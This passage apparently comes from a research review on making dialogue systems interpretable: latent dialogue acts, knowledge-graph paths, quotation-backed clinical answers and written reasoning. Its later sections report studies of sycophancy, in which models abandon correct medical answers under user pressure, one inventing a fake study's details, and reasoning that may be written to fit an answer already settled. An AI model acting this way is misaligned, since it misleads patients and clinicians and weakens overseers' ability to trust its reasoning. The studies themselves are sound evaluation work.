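The training data do not contain the states, so training alternates between two steps. The first step computes how probable each sequence of states is, given the conversation and the current networks. The second adjusts the networks to make the real replies and those states more probable.

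Madan and colleagues used four collections of conversations about restaurants and in-car assistance, and replaced details such as names and times with placeholders. Their network's BLEU score averaged 26.8 over seven test sets, some of which overlap. HRED, a neural model that keeps a record of the conversation that people can't read, averaged 31.9. When the researchers instead used each correct reply to pick the best state, the sentences those states produce averaged 36.4. They take this to mean that a network with perfect state tracking could match HRED, but 36.4 is an upper limit that relies on seeing the correct reply first.

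The researchers judged interpretability by reading examples. One state produces replies about the time of an event. The messages that lead to it from the start of a conversation ask when an event is, so the researchers named this group of messages `request_event_time`. They also drew the states and the moves between them as a tree, which a domain expert could edit in an ordinary chatbot tool. They did not report asking an expert to try this, or asking anyone else to name the states.

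The replies are crude because there are so few states. The state for event times covers both replies that give only the time and replies that also give the date. The system uses the most likely reply, so a user who asks for the time and date gets only the time.

### Separate models for the user and the system

In *Learning Interpretable Latent Dialogue Actions With Less Supervision*, Hudeček and Dušek (2022) assigned codes only to the system's replies. A plain autoencoder turns each user message into a list of numbers, and a variational autoencoder assigns each system reply several codes, each with 20 possible values. For training, they needed only transcripts and the database queries made during the conversations, which a call centre would have in its logs.

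They tested the model on CamRest676, a set of 676 conversations about restaurants, and on two larger collections, MultiWOZ and the in-car conversations. One version of the model had attention, which lets the writer look back at individual words in the user's message. These are the results on CamRest676:

| Measure | Without attention | With attention |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 15.1 | 17.1 |
| Correct entity, when a reply mentions one | 24% | 81% |
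| Mutual information between codes and reply | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| Dialogue act predicted correctly from the codes | 75.3% | 61.6% |

Attention made the replies much more accurate, because the codes cannot hold every name and address. It also let the writer rely less on the codes. On MultiWOZ, the mutual information between codes and reply fell from 0.27 to 0.05, so a reader can learn less about the reply from the codes.

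Neither version was ready for use. The version without attention successfully completed 28% of CamRest676 conversations and 10% of MultiWOZ conversations, while a model trained with full labels completed 73% and 85%.

To explain the codes, Hudeček and Dušek trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the codes that ends in a named dialogue act. The tree was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 41.7% for always guessing the most common act. A tree with at most four questions on any path was still right 73% of the time, and it is small enough for a person to follow on one page.

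But the tree has to learn from labelled acts, so explaining the dialogue model still requires labels, even though the model was trained without them. For CamRest676, Hudeček and Dušek produced these labels with hand-written rules. The tree also shows only which act a code stands for, not what in the conversation led the model to choose that code.

### Naming the codes

Each code is a number without a name, and people usually name it by reading a few of its utterances. Zhao and colleagues tested this method on the in-car conversations. Two experts read five random utterances for each code and chose a name that fitted as many of them as possible. Five other people then saw the name with five new utterances from the same code and selected those that matched. They selected 71.3% of the utterances for DI-VAE and 74.9% for DI-VST, so more than a quarter of the utterances in each case did not fit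 their code's name.

Some names fit only because they are vague. One DI-VST code named "requests" includes both "how about other coffee?" and "11 am please". In the network built by Madan and colleagues, the top reply for state 22 is "setting navigation now", and the second is about the weather. Several of their states also produce "you are welcome", so different state numbers don't necessarily mean that the system is doing different things.

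Hudeček and Dušek also had an expert name each combination of codes after reading sample utterances. These names gave the right act 58.7% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the decision tree. The codes evidently contained information about the acts that the expert missed. The expert may have missed it partly because they had to name whole combinations, while the tree could use one code at a time.

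Naming a code from a few samples is especially risky when its dangerous utterances are rare. Suppose 2% of a code's utterances tell users to stop taking their tablets and the rest give harmless advice. The chance that five random samples include none of the dangerous ones is $0.98^5$, or about 90%. The expert would probably name the code "advice", and a clinician would see that reassuring name every time the system used the code. The expert would have to read about 150 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous utterance. The expert may also have to rename the codes whenever developers retrain the model, because the new codes may divide the utterances differently.

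A similar difficulty arises with video. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) examines whether codes learned from the changes between frames capture what someone did or just irrelevant changes in the scene.

### Latent actions in large language models

Researchers have recently built latent actions into large language models, mostly to train the models more efficiently. Few have tried to make the replies easier to understand.

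*Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds 64 codes to Llama-3.1-8B. A policy chooses one code before each token, and reinforcement learning adjusts only that policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead treats every token as a choice from a vocabulary of about 128,000. The model with codes scored 42.4 on 500 mathematics problems, compared with 38.2 for ordinary reinforcement learning.

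Each code applies to a single token, so it covers much less than a plan for a reply. During training, an encoder reads the next token and picks the code that helps predict it. Jia and colleagues found that the words each code produced mostly had similar meanings. One code tended to produce "java", "python" and "ruby", but another mixed words about time with names of people and places. A clinician reading a record of these codes would see one for every word but still not know whether the reply was meant to be a question or advice.

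Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, applied the same approach to conversation. They gave 128 codes to versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which handles text and images, and trained these models for role-play and personalised chat. The models scored about 4% better on average than those trained token by token. The researchers acknowledge that the codes lack interpretability and that it is unclear what concepts they capture.

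Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, come closer to the original aim by using one code for a whole response. They found that the empty-code problem is worse in a pretrained language model, because it already predicts responses well without any code. The model therefore starts out ignoring the code, and ignoring it is also an optimal solution under the usual objective. Their alternative gives more weight to tokens that were hard for the original model to predict, which are often where one strategy diverges from another.

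They tested this on artificial tasks such as sorting lists and finding a path through a grid. They took a code from one problem, used it on a related one, and had a program check whether both solutions followed the same strategy. This is a better test than using the model's own encoder to check, and codes learned with the new objective did better on it than codes learned with the usual one. But the same region of codes could stand for different strategies in different kinds of task, so a reader would need to know the task to interpret a code. The codes are also continuous. Nobody has shown that the method works for open conversation, where no program can reliably identify which strategy a reply follows.

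Other recent systems avoid the problem of naming learned categories by naming them in advance. *V-VAE* (2025), a framework for human-like chat, keeps the structure of a variational autoencoder but defines the aspects of its code in advance and uses a large language model as the encoder. *Latent-IM* (2026) predicts the next dialogue move from a speech model's activations. For *PeerMathDial* (2026), a collection of conversations between pupils solving mathematics problems, a language model drafted a list of dialogue acts from the conversations and labelled every turn, and experts then checked the labels. Labelling this way costs much less, and the cost of labels was the main reason for learning codes without them.

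## Tracing a reply to facts in a graph or a source text

A dialogue act or a learned code shows what kind of reply to expect, but not which facts the reply is based on. Some systems therefore also display those facts, either as a path through a knowledge graph or as a passage from a source text.

### A two-step walk

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple, made up of an entity, a named relation and a second entity. One example is (prednisolone, may cause, insomnia). Dialogue systems that use such a graph generally work like this:

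1. Find an entity from the conversation in the graph.
2. Score every relation that leads out of it, given the conversation.
3. Follow a relation to the next entity, then repeat for a set number of steps, with the option of staying put.
4. Pass the facts found to the network that writes the reply.

If relation $i$ out of entity $v$ has score $s_i$ in conversation $c$, its probability is

$$P(i \mid v, c) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

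Suppose the user who sleeps three hours a night says her new tablets are prednisolone, a steroid. In a small invented graph, prednisolone has three outgoing relations: `may cause` leads to insomnia (score 2), `usual timing` to a morning dose (score 1), and `treats` to asthma (score 0). Their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, respectively. From insomnia, the walk can follow `eased by` to the morning dose (score 1, probability 0.73) or stay where it is (score 0, probability 0.27). The morning dose and asthma have no outgoing relations, so a walk that reaches either one stays there.

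| Path from prednisolone | First step | Second step | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| `may cause` insomnia, `eased by` morning dose | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| `usual timing` morning dose, stay | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| `may cause` insomnia, stay | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| `treats` asthma, stay | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

The most likely path gives a reason that a clinician can check, namely that the drug can disturb sleep and that taking it in the morning helps. But the morning dose has a total probability of 0.73, and a third of that comes from a path unrelated to sleep. As with dialogue acts, the displayed path explains the choice only if the system samples a single path and uses nothing else.

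### Conversations with recorded paths

To train a system to walk through a graph like this, researchers need examples of the paths people take. *OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019) collected them by pairing hired workers. One worker started a conversation about a given film, book, athlete or singer. The other saw a list of facts one or two steps away in the graph, picked the most natural one and wrote a reply around it. The pair continued for about six messages, with new facts appearing as they went.

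The collection has 15,673 conversations and 91,209 turns. Its graph comes from Freebase, a public database, and contains 1,190,658 triples, 100,813 entities and 1,358 kinds of relation.

The workers chose a path before they wrote, so the path did influence the reply. But Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, found that 54.8% of the replies also mention entities that neither the earlier conversation nor the facts one step away in the graph support. A model trained to imitate these replies may well learn to add unsupported entities too.

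Moon and colleagues trained a model to predict which entity the next speaker would mention, and the path to it. The model does not write replies. Its first choice was right 13.2% of the time, and the right entity was among its top ten 47.9% of the time. A version given only the starting entities, without the surrounding words, was right on its first choice 10.7% of the time, so the text of the conversation added little to first-choice accuracy.

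The scores are low partly because a chat can go in many directions. After a remark that the footballer Müller had won the Bravo Award, the human path ended at "forward", a playing position. The model's path led from the award to another winner, Lionel Messi, who would also have been a good topic.

### Selecting the facts before writing

A single entity provides little content for a reply. *Knowledge Aware Conversation Generation with Explainable Reasoning over Augmented Graphs* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2019) therefore presents AKGCM, a chat model that adds whole sentences to the graph. For films, these include plot summaries and viewers' comments, which the model links to the entities they mention.

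At each step of the walk, AKGCM adds up three scores for every candidate. The first comes from a network that takes the message and the walk so far as input. The second measures how similar the candidate is to the message. For the third, a reading-comprehension model selects the most likely answer from the combined text of all the candidates, and each candidate's score depends on how much it overlaps with that answer. The text at the end of the walk then goes, with the user's message, to the model that generates the reply.

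Liu and colleagues call the system explainable because it selects knowledge on a graph before it writes. Their evidence is their own inspection of the paths, in which they noticed, for example, that messages beginning "what do you think" led to viewers' comments. The training method is a reason for caution about these paths, because the selector received a reward of 1 if it ended at the text behind the human reply and 0 otherwise, whether or not its route made sense.

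The link from the selected text to the reply is easier to see, because the writer often copied the text almost word for word. In one published example, the reply repeats a viewer's comment, including the plan to see the film "a second and possibly third time". A reader could trace this reply to its source, but it would still be false coming from a chatbot, which has never seen the film.

In *Towards Improving Interpretability of Language Model Generation through a Structured Knowledge Discovery Approach*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to choose the relevant entities and the triples about them together, with a penalty when the two do not match. Templates turn the triples into sentences, and BART, a pretrained language model, writes the text. When a user in a sample conversation mentions Prince Gong's Mansion in Beijing and asks what tickets cost, the system selects the triple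 with the price, 40 yuan, and gives that price in its reply.

Readers can compare the selected facts with the text to look for discrepancies. The same system writes reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. In one illustration, a player has 12 points in the selected facts but 22 in the sentence, which matches the total from his listed shots. The example is described as hypothetical, so the mismatch may be a slip in preparing it, but a careful reader could catch a real error the same way.

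### Training the walk through the reply

AKGCM trains its selector and writer separately. *Towards Large-Scale Interpretable Knowledge Graph Reasoning for Dialogue Systems* (Tuan, Beygi and colleagues, 2022) describes *DiffKG*, which trains both together so that training on mistakes in the reply can also correct the walk through the graph. To make this possible, DiffKG weights all the relations instead of choosing one.

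The graph becomes three large tables, mostly zeros, with a row for each triple. $M_h$ records the triple's first entity, $M_r$ its relation and $M_t$ its second entity. If $\mathbf{e}_h$ holds a weight for each entity at step $h$ and $\mathbf{r}_h$ a weight for each relation, the basic step is

$$\mathbf{e}_{h+1} \propto M_t^{\top}\left(M_h \mathbf{e}_h \odot M_r \mathbf{r}_h\right).$$

$M_h \mathbf{e}_h$ gives each triple the weight of its first entity, and $M_r \mathbf{r}_h$ gives it the weight of its relation. For each triple, $\odot$ multiplies these two weights, and $M_t^{\top}$ adds the product to the weight of the second entity. After each step, the model rescales the weights to keep them from shrinking toward zero. These steps are all ordinary arithmetic, so the training procedure can calculate how a change in any relation's weight would have changed the reply.

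The drawback is that the walk no longer follows one path. In the prednisolone example, weight would spread to insomnia, the morning dose and asthma at once, and the weights from both routes to the morning dose would be added together. Tuan and colleagues show this when a driver asks about a doctor's appointment and the model follows the date and time relations together. This is useful for the driver, but showing any single path on the screen would simplify what the model did.

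The entities with the highest weights then go to the model that writes the reply, along with the whole conversation, so the reply may not use them. In one case, a user asks about Don Hall, and the path correctly leads to *The Princess and the Frog*, which the graph lists him as writing, but the reply credits him with "The Little Dolls" instead. Someone who checked only the path would miss the error.

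Tuan and colleagues tested the model on requests to an in-car assistant, with and without access to the facts in the graph. Access raised the share of exactly correct answers from 10.5% to 27.5% overall, but on yes-or-no questions, such as whether it will snow this week, the model was right 70.6% of the time in both cases. A path shown beside one of these yes-or-no answers would look like its basis, even though access to the graph made the model no more accurate on such questions.

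The graph did make DiffKG less sensitive to irrelevant changes. Shuffling the facts lowered the score of a comparison model, which received them as ordinary text, from 29.0% to 17.0%, while DiffKG stayed at 27.5%.

### Repairing a finished reply

A dialogue model given the right facts can still invent others. Dziri and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early language model, the correct triples from OpenDialKG and asked people to check 1,500 of its replies. When the model always chose the most probable next word, 21% of replies contained something the facts did not support. The share rose to 40% when it chose at random among the 20 most probable words. Most of the errors were new entities, such as the wrong book by an author.

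Their repair system, Neural Path Hunter, works on the finished reply:

1. A critic, a classifier that labels each word, flags names that seem unsupported.
2. The system blanks out the flagged names.
3. A language model computes from the surrounding text what kind of entity belongs in each gap.
4. The system scores the entities in the nearby part of the graph and inserts the best match.

For instance, a reply from GPT-2 listed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* as other books by Roald Dahl. The system replaced these titles with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

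The researchers trained the critic on errors they made on purpose. In 60% of cases they swapped in an unrelated entity of the same type, and in the rest they reversed a fact, so that the novel *Crescendo* became the author of Becca Fitzpatrick. On 500 replies that people had checked, 83% of the words the critic flagged were real errors, but it found only 61% of the errors, leaving the rest in the replies.

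Human judges also rated 200 flagged replies from each of three chatbots before and after the repair. Before it, 95.5% to 97.5% of the replies contained unsupported content, depending on the chatbot. Afterward, 56.5% to 59.0% still did, and the repaired replies were slightly less fluent.

The graph determines the repaired names, but the chatbot wrote the rest of the sentence before the graph was consulted. Showing the graph path beside the final reply would explain why the reply names *The BFG*, but not why the chatbot listed Dahl's other books.

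### Path accuracy and reply quality

A system can find the right fact and still write a poor reply, or write a good reply from a different fact, so fact selection and reply quality need separate scores. BLEU measures how similar a reply is to one written by a human.

| System and test | Choosing the fact | BLEU of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG's model | Right entity first: 13.2% | Writes no replies |
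| AKGCM, films | Right text first: 42.0% | 30.8 |
| AKGCM, general topics | Right text first: 18.2% | 5.5 |
| DiffKG, OpenDialKG | Right path first: 26.8% | 15.4 |
| Neural Path Hunter, OpenDialKG | Right name first: 73% | 11.3 |
| Structured knowledge system, travel | F1: 87.1% | 28.5 |
| Structured knowledge system, films | F1: 77.0% | 8.5 |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ. Neural Path Hunter's 73% is for filling gaps in human replies, which is much easier than predicting where a conversation will go. F1 combines the share of selected facts that were right with the share of right facts that the system selected.

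The table shows that the two scores are only loosely connected. The structured knowledge system was good at choosing facts about films, but its replies had little wording in common with the human ones. DiffKG's underlying model had a BLEU score of 14.5 without the graph, less than a point below DiffKG's. AKGCM chose the right film text slightly more often than a rival without a graph (42.0% against 40.8%), but had a lower BLEU score (30.8 against 32.5). Human judges found its replies more appropriate in 13% of cases and less appropriate in 4%, and saw no difference in the rest.

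The 2025 system beat older networks on reply quality in all three subjects, but Liu and colleagues did not test BART without the selector on conversations, so BART itself may account for much of the improvement. They did make this comparison for the basketball reports. Three judges rated reports of 30 games, and adding the selector raised accuracy from 3.37 to 4.03 out of 5 but lowered fluency from 4.27 to 3.73. When a conversation calls for no facts, the selector passes nothing to BART, which may then have trouble keeping the conversation going.

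### Support from a source text

Most medical knowledge is in guidelines and articles, and turning it into triples loses conditions and exceptions. A system can instead cite a passage from the source. Someone then has to judge whether the passage supports the reply, which is not easy.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) sets out a two-stage standard. The judge first asks whether the reply can be understood in its context. If so, the judge asks whether an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to $P$, $s$", where $P$ is the source and $s$ is what the reply says.

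The first stage matters because replies in conversation are rarely complete statements. In one example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out. The system answers, "he was 25 years old". On its own, this sentence could be about anyone at any time, so the judge has to read it as a claim that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released.

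The source paragraph gives Harrison's date of birth, February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. It doesn't mention his age at the release, but a reader can work it out from the two dates, so the reply passes. Other cases need outside knowledge. A source that lists the running times of three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy.

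The standard does not test whether the source is true, so a reply that faithfully repeats an outdated guideline passes. A correct reply fails if the passage does not support it. Rashkin and colleagues expect people to judge the quality of sources separately. The standard also requires only that the system supply a supporting passage with its reply, regardless of how it produced the reply.

### Clinical answers with verbatim quotations

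A link to a long guideline is of little use to a clinician with two minutes to spare. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can quote the supporting text next to each claim. They used four American guidelines, on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, and 222 questions that a language model wrote from particular sections. Fourteen models received the same retrieved sections for each question and were told to answer in two or three sentences, attaching a short, exact quotation to every claim.

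The researchers then put every sentence that made a clinical claim through a series of checks:

- Coverage: does the claim have a citation?
- Verbatim quotation: do the quoted words appear in the cited section, apart from differences in formatting or a marked omission?
- Partial support: do the quotations support at least some of the claim?
- Certified claim: do they support every point in it?

A program checked the wording of the quotations. A language model, given only the question, the claim and its quotations, judged whether the quotations supported the claim. Its judgments agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 claims (kappa 0.86 and 0.81). The table gives the share of each model's claims that passed each check and all earlier ones.

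| Model | Covered | Verbatim | Partly supported | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, often misquoted or left claims without a citation, while the larger models did not. Claude Opus 5 quoted exactly every time, but its quotations fully supported little more than a third of its claims.

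Of Claude Opus 5's 401 quoted claims that were not fully supported by their quotations, 347 contained details that the quotations left out. In one answer, the model recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. The quotation confirms the dose and the purpose but does not mention 12 weeks. Most of the other claims overstated the strength of a recommendation, for example by turning "should" into "must".

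Under a strict measure, a sentence can fail even when most of its points are supported. If a sentence makes five points, and each has an independent 80% chance of appearing in the quotation, all five will appear only about 33% of the time ($0.8^5$). Claude Opus 5 wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, but this explains only part of its lower rate of full support. Among claims of under 25 words, 59% of Claude Opus 5's were fully supported, compared with 81% of GPT-5.4's.

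The instructions, which asked for a short passage, also affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point, Claude Opus 5's score rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4's to 88.2%.

Advice with a low score can still be correct. A second model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read and found the missing evidence for 316 claims. Counting that evidence would raise Claude Opus 5's share of fully supported claims to 85.1%. But a clinician who sees only the original quotation would have to do that search herself. The test conditions were also favourable, because the guidelines contained the answer to every question.

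### Support and reliance

A quotation that supports a claim is little evidence of how the model arrived at it. The second model found these passages after the answer was finished, so it could not have chosen them because they produced the answer. Yet they support the claims just as well as quotations the first model might have attached. Claude Opus 5 may have taken the 12-week figure from the guideline it was given or remembered it from training.

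An intervention test could help show whether the model took the figure from the guideline. A researcher would change 12 weeks to 16 in a test copy, and if the model still answered 12, it got the figure elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues compared claims with quotations but made no such edits. The same test would work on a graph, where a researcher would change a book's author or a drug's side effect and check whether the reply changes to match.

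Even a system that passed would not explain why it chose those facts. The prednisolone walk shows that insomnia scored higher than asthma, but not why, because the scores come from a neural network that nobody can interpret. A reply can also leave out facts that matter as much as the ones it includes. When a driver asked DiffKG for the closest grocery store, it correctly described one that was four miles away but did not mention another at the same distance. A health chatbot could accurately quote a guideline on morning doses of prednisolone and have every claim certified, yet fail to warn that suddenly stopping a long course can be dangerous.

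Graph paths and quotations also don't explain a reply's tone. The same fact about steroids can reassure a user or make her feel foolish for asking, and a graph triple doesn't record the difference. Sources are useful in practice because users can check claims against them, though it would take user studies to find out whether they do. A reply to someone who has just lost a parent may contain no claim to check. Writing one mostly takes common sense about grief, which some systems write out as text before they reply.

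## Written reasoning before the reply

When a user says that her father died on Sunday, she does not add that she is probably exhausted, that there may be a funeral to arrange, or that this is a bad time for sleep tips. People leave such things out because they expect the listener to know them. A dialogue model may take them into account, but the reply alone often won't show whether it did. Several systems therefore have the model write out its assumptions or reasoning as ordinary text before it replies.

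### A fact, then the reply

Zhou, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Think Before You Speak*, trained a chat model to write everyday facts before each reply. No collection paired conversations with the facts behind them, so they searched ConceptNet, a public graph of common knowledge, for facts that link a word in one message to a word in the next. If one person says he needs to buy flowers for his wife and the other suggests red roses, the fact that a rose is a type of flower links "flowers" to "roses". This matching found facts for about a third of their 159,000 training examples.

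Each fact is rewritten as a short question and answer, such as "What is a type of flower? Rose is a type of flower." A single network is then trained to write the fact from the conversation, and to write the reply from the conversation and the fact. In use, the network receives only the conversation and writes the fact, then the reply.

Human judges rated the facts for 300 test conversations. About 85% of the facts made sense, and about the same share were relevant to the conversation. 44% of the model's facts were not in ConceptNet, and these were about as good as the rest, so the model had not simply memorised the graph. The judges also found the replies more informative, specific and sensible than those of the same model trained without facts.

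Zhou and colleagues call the facts a faithful explanation of the reply. The judges thought the replies used 77% of the facts, but this measures agreement between the facts and the replies. As a stronger test, the researchers replaced the model's facts with facts from an unrelated conversation, and the replies became significantly worse on four of six measures. This shows that the facts affect the reply, but not that a reply changes to match a new fact, which a reader would need to know.

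The facts the model writes before replying can help developers trace its mistakes. In one conversation, a man in a hunting shack sees something moving in the woods and grabs his gun. The model writes that "move" is related to "change", then asks him whether he changed his mind. The question is absurd, but a developer can see at once where it probably came from. In another conversation, however, the model writes facts about men being young, then gives a reply about anger and hurt that uses none of them.

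The researchers found the training facts by looking at replies that people had already written. A fact counted if it connected two messages, whether or not the speaker had it in mind.

### One inference or ten

Most of the inferences a model can draw from a conversation are useless for the next reply. In *Leveraging Explicit Reasoning for Inference Integration in Commonsense-Augmented Dialogue Models*, Finch and Choi (2024) tested whether a model should select from these inferences in a separate step before replying. For each of 100 everyday conversations, a small model wrote ten inferences of different kinds, such as what the other person feels, wants or will probably do next. In the implicit version, GPT-3.5 received all ten, with an instruction to ignore the irrelevant ones, and wrote a reply. In the explicit version, it first selected the most useful inference and then wrote a reply based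 on it.

Judges preferred the explicit version's replies to the implicit version's (63.7% to 36.3%). They also found the explicit replies more engaging and more specific, but the difference in naturalness (55.3% to 44.7%) was not statistically significant. Selecting a kind of inference may not fully explain these results, because the explicit version was also instructed to answer the other person's questions first, and its worked examples matched the kind of inference it had selected.

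The version that explicitly selects one inference is also easier to check, because a reader can see a specific possible reason for the reply, and a tester could swap that inference for another to see whether the reply changes. When ten inferences are shown, the reader can't tell which of them, if any, affected the reply.

Written thoughts can also make replies worse. Finch and Choi tested an earlier system called Doctor, in which a specially trained model writes a chain of inferences for GPT-3.5 to use. Judges preferred GPT-3.5 without the inferences in 80.7% of comparisons.

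### Reasoning models and MIThinker

Reasoning models now write text before the reply in every kind of conversation, without a graph of facts or a fixed list of inferences. Developers train them, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in this text, which is usually called a chain of thought. As with a dialogue act, the model still receives the conversation as input when it writes the reply, so the reply doesn't have to depend on the chain of thought.

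Written reasoning can hold far more than an act label. For the user who sleeps badly on prednisolone, a model might write that steroids can disturb sleep, that she may be taking them in the evening, and that three hours a night could be dangerous, and end with a plan to ask when she takes them. AMIE's plan before each message is a narrower version of this. A clinician can read such text without learning any codes. But it has no fixed vocabulary, so a tester can't simply replace "ask" with "advise" and has to decide which sentences to edit.

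General reasoning may not help much with counselling. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, built a small model that writes only a counsellor's thoughts and leaves the reply to a general model such as GPT-4o. It covers motivational interviewing, in which a counsellor helps people find their own reasons to change a habit such as drinking. Nobody had recorded what counsellors think during sessions, so the researchers reconstructed it:

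1. They took 110 demonstration sessions performed by actors, with a label for the strategy behind each of the counsellor's replies.
2. A large language model read the conversation, the strategy and the counsellor's actual reply. It then wrote what the counsellor might have been thinking about the client's beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and trust, and why the strategy suited them.
3. GPT-4o wrote one reply with this thought and one without it. The researchers kept the thought if it brought the reply closer in meaning to the real one. Otherwise the large model criticised and rewrote it, up to five times.
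4. They trained a model with about 3 billion parameters on the resulting thoughts, with 31,444 in the whole collection. They then used reinforcement learning to reward complete thoughts, agreement with the reconstructed ones, and reasoning that a separate scoring model rated highly.

The thoughts average about 300 tokens, and the replies average 28. Yang and colleagues tested the system on 190 clients simulated by GPT-4o. CAMI, in the last row, is an earlier system that runs several modules at every turn.

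| Counsellor, all using GPT-4o | Sessions that evoked motivation to change | Reflections per question | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 31.5% | 0.28 | 1.6 |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 33.2% | 0.30 | 2.9 |
| With MIThinker | 46.8% | 1.17 | 4.8 |
| CAMI | 53.1% | 0.76 | 32.8 |

Human counsellors in the good demonstration sessions made 1.28 reflections per question. MIThinker brought GPT-4o close to that ratio, while a general instruction to reason step by step hardly changed it. GPT-4o wrote the replies in every row, so MIThinker's thoughts probably do alter them, but comparing replies with and without the thoughts cannot show which part of the thoughts made the difference. A tester would have to change an entry, for example by describing the client as distrusting the counsellor instead of trusting them, and see whether the reply becomes more careful.

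Three experts also rated thoughts from 60 points in the sessions. MIThinker's accuracy averaged 0.80 out of 1 for the client's beliefs and 0.76 for trust, and its reasons for choosing a strategy scored 0.65. The experts rated whether each thought fit the client, but not whether the reply followed it.

The training thoughts, like the facts in *Think Before You Speak*, came from working backwards from finished replies. The method selects for thoughts that would have led to the reply, and the last reward favours reasoning that reads well. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is training for plausibility. The resulting thoughts may be useful, but the fact that they make sense isn't evidence that they are faithful.

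### When users push back

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can plausibly justify an answer without mentioning the cue in the question that swayed the model. In a health conversation, that cue may be the user's opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users against the evidence. Guo and colleagues measured how often models abandon correct medical answers, but the models in their study did not write out their reasoning. Two studies from August 2026 also examined models' written reasoning.

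Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, put 500 medical questions to five open models and had a simulated user assert a false answer. They varied the user's claimed profession, the fake evidence, the timing of the claim, and whether the model's instructions included the verified answer. With ten repetitions, this came to 1.2 million trials. Models adopted the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question, and in 6.99% when the user raised it after a correct answer. When challenged after a correct answer, one DeepSeek model adopted the false claim in 9.8% of trials with laypeople and 20.8% with self-described physicians.

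The researchers then had GPT-5.2 sort every sentence in 235,765 reasoning texts from two of the models into four types: medical reasoning, assessment of the user's claim or credentials, self-reflection (going back over the model's own answer), and everything else. All the texts came from trials in which the model had the verified answer. After a challenge, the models gave in less than 2% of the time when their reasoning contained little self-reflection, and about 77% of the time when self-reflection made up more than 40% of the sentences. When the false claim came with the question, the amount of self-reflection made little difference.

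The same model's written reasoning differed greatly between two examples, both involving a question about taste disorders and a supposed nurse who cited a fake article. When she cited it to challenge the model's answer, 62% of the sentences in the reasoning discussed her claim and evidence, and the model noticed that the citation was implausible and kept its answer. When she cited it along with the question, 20% of the sentences discussed them. The model invented an author and a study method for the article and agreed with her, so its reasoning gave readers detailed support for a false medical claim.

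Ping and colleagues say that their results establish neither a cause nor its direction. Self-reflection may lead models to abandon correct answers, but a model that is already about to concede might also write sentences that prepare the concession, or uncertainty about the question might produce both the self-reflection and the change of answer. An overseer could still use the pattern as a warning sign and flag any reply that follows a lot of self-reflection, without knowing why self-reflection and changed answers go together.

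In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) directly compared models' reasoning with their final answers. They gave five recent models questions about images, including clock faces, mathematical figures and pathology slides, and kept the questions that each model answered correctly. The user then asserted a wrong answer in one of five ways, such as a flat statement or an appeal to authority. Three language models judged whether the model had given in to the user in its reasoning and, separately, in its final answer.

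The reasoning and the answer almost always gave way to pressure together. The rates at which they did so differed by an average of 1.39 percentage points when the pressure came with the question, and by 0.77 points when it came in a second turn. The same judges labelled both parts, so the answer may have affected how they read the reasoning, though their labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

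### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose a model answers 100 questions under pressure, and both its reasoning and its answer give way on the same 40. At least three arrangements could produce this result:

- The user's claim changes the reasoning, and the reasoning changes the answer.
- The user's claim changes the reasoning and the answer separately.
- The user's claim settles the answer, and the model writes reasoning to fit.

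The third case is possible even though the reasoning appears before the answer, because the network may in effect have determined its answer before it writes the first word. The reasoning and the answer agree perfectly in all three cases, but correcting the reasoning would also correct the answer only in the first.

Islam and colleagues ran an intervention test on the three models whose providers allow outsiders to insert reasoning. They took questions on which a model had given in to all five kinds of pressure and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had written before the pressure began. They left the image and the user's false claim in place, and the model had to write only the final answer.

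On the mathematics questions, the correct answer returned in 79.2% of cases. Two models recovered almost every time and the third about half the time. On the yes-or-no pathology questions, the correct answer returned in only 31.4% of cases. Written reasoning therefore seems to affect the answer much more when the answer has to be derived in steps than when it depends on a judgement about what an image shows. However, the restored reasoning on the mathematics questions probably stated or nearly stated the right answer, so the model may have copied the conclusion without following the steps.

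Anyone who read only the agreement figures would have trusted the reasoning equally in both subjects. Many questions people ask a health chatbot, such as whether a mole looks worrying or whether a friend sounds suicidal, are probably more like the pathology slides than the mathematics. If so, a clinician who corrects the chatbot's reasoning may not change its advice.

### Visible, faithful, locatable, useful to a monitor

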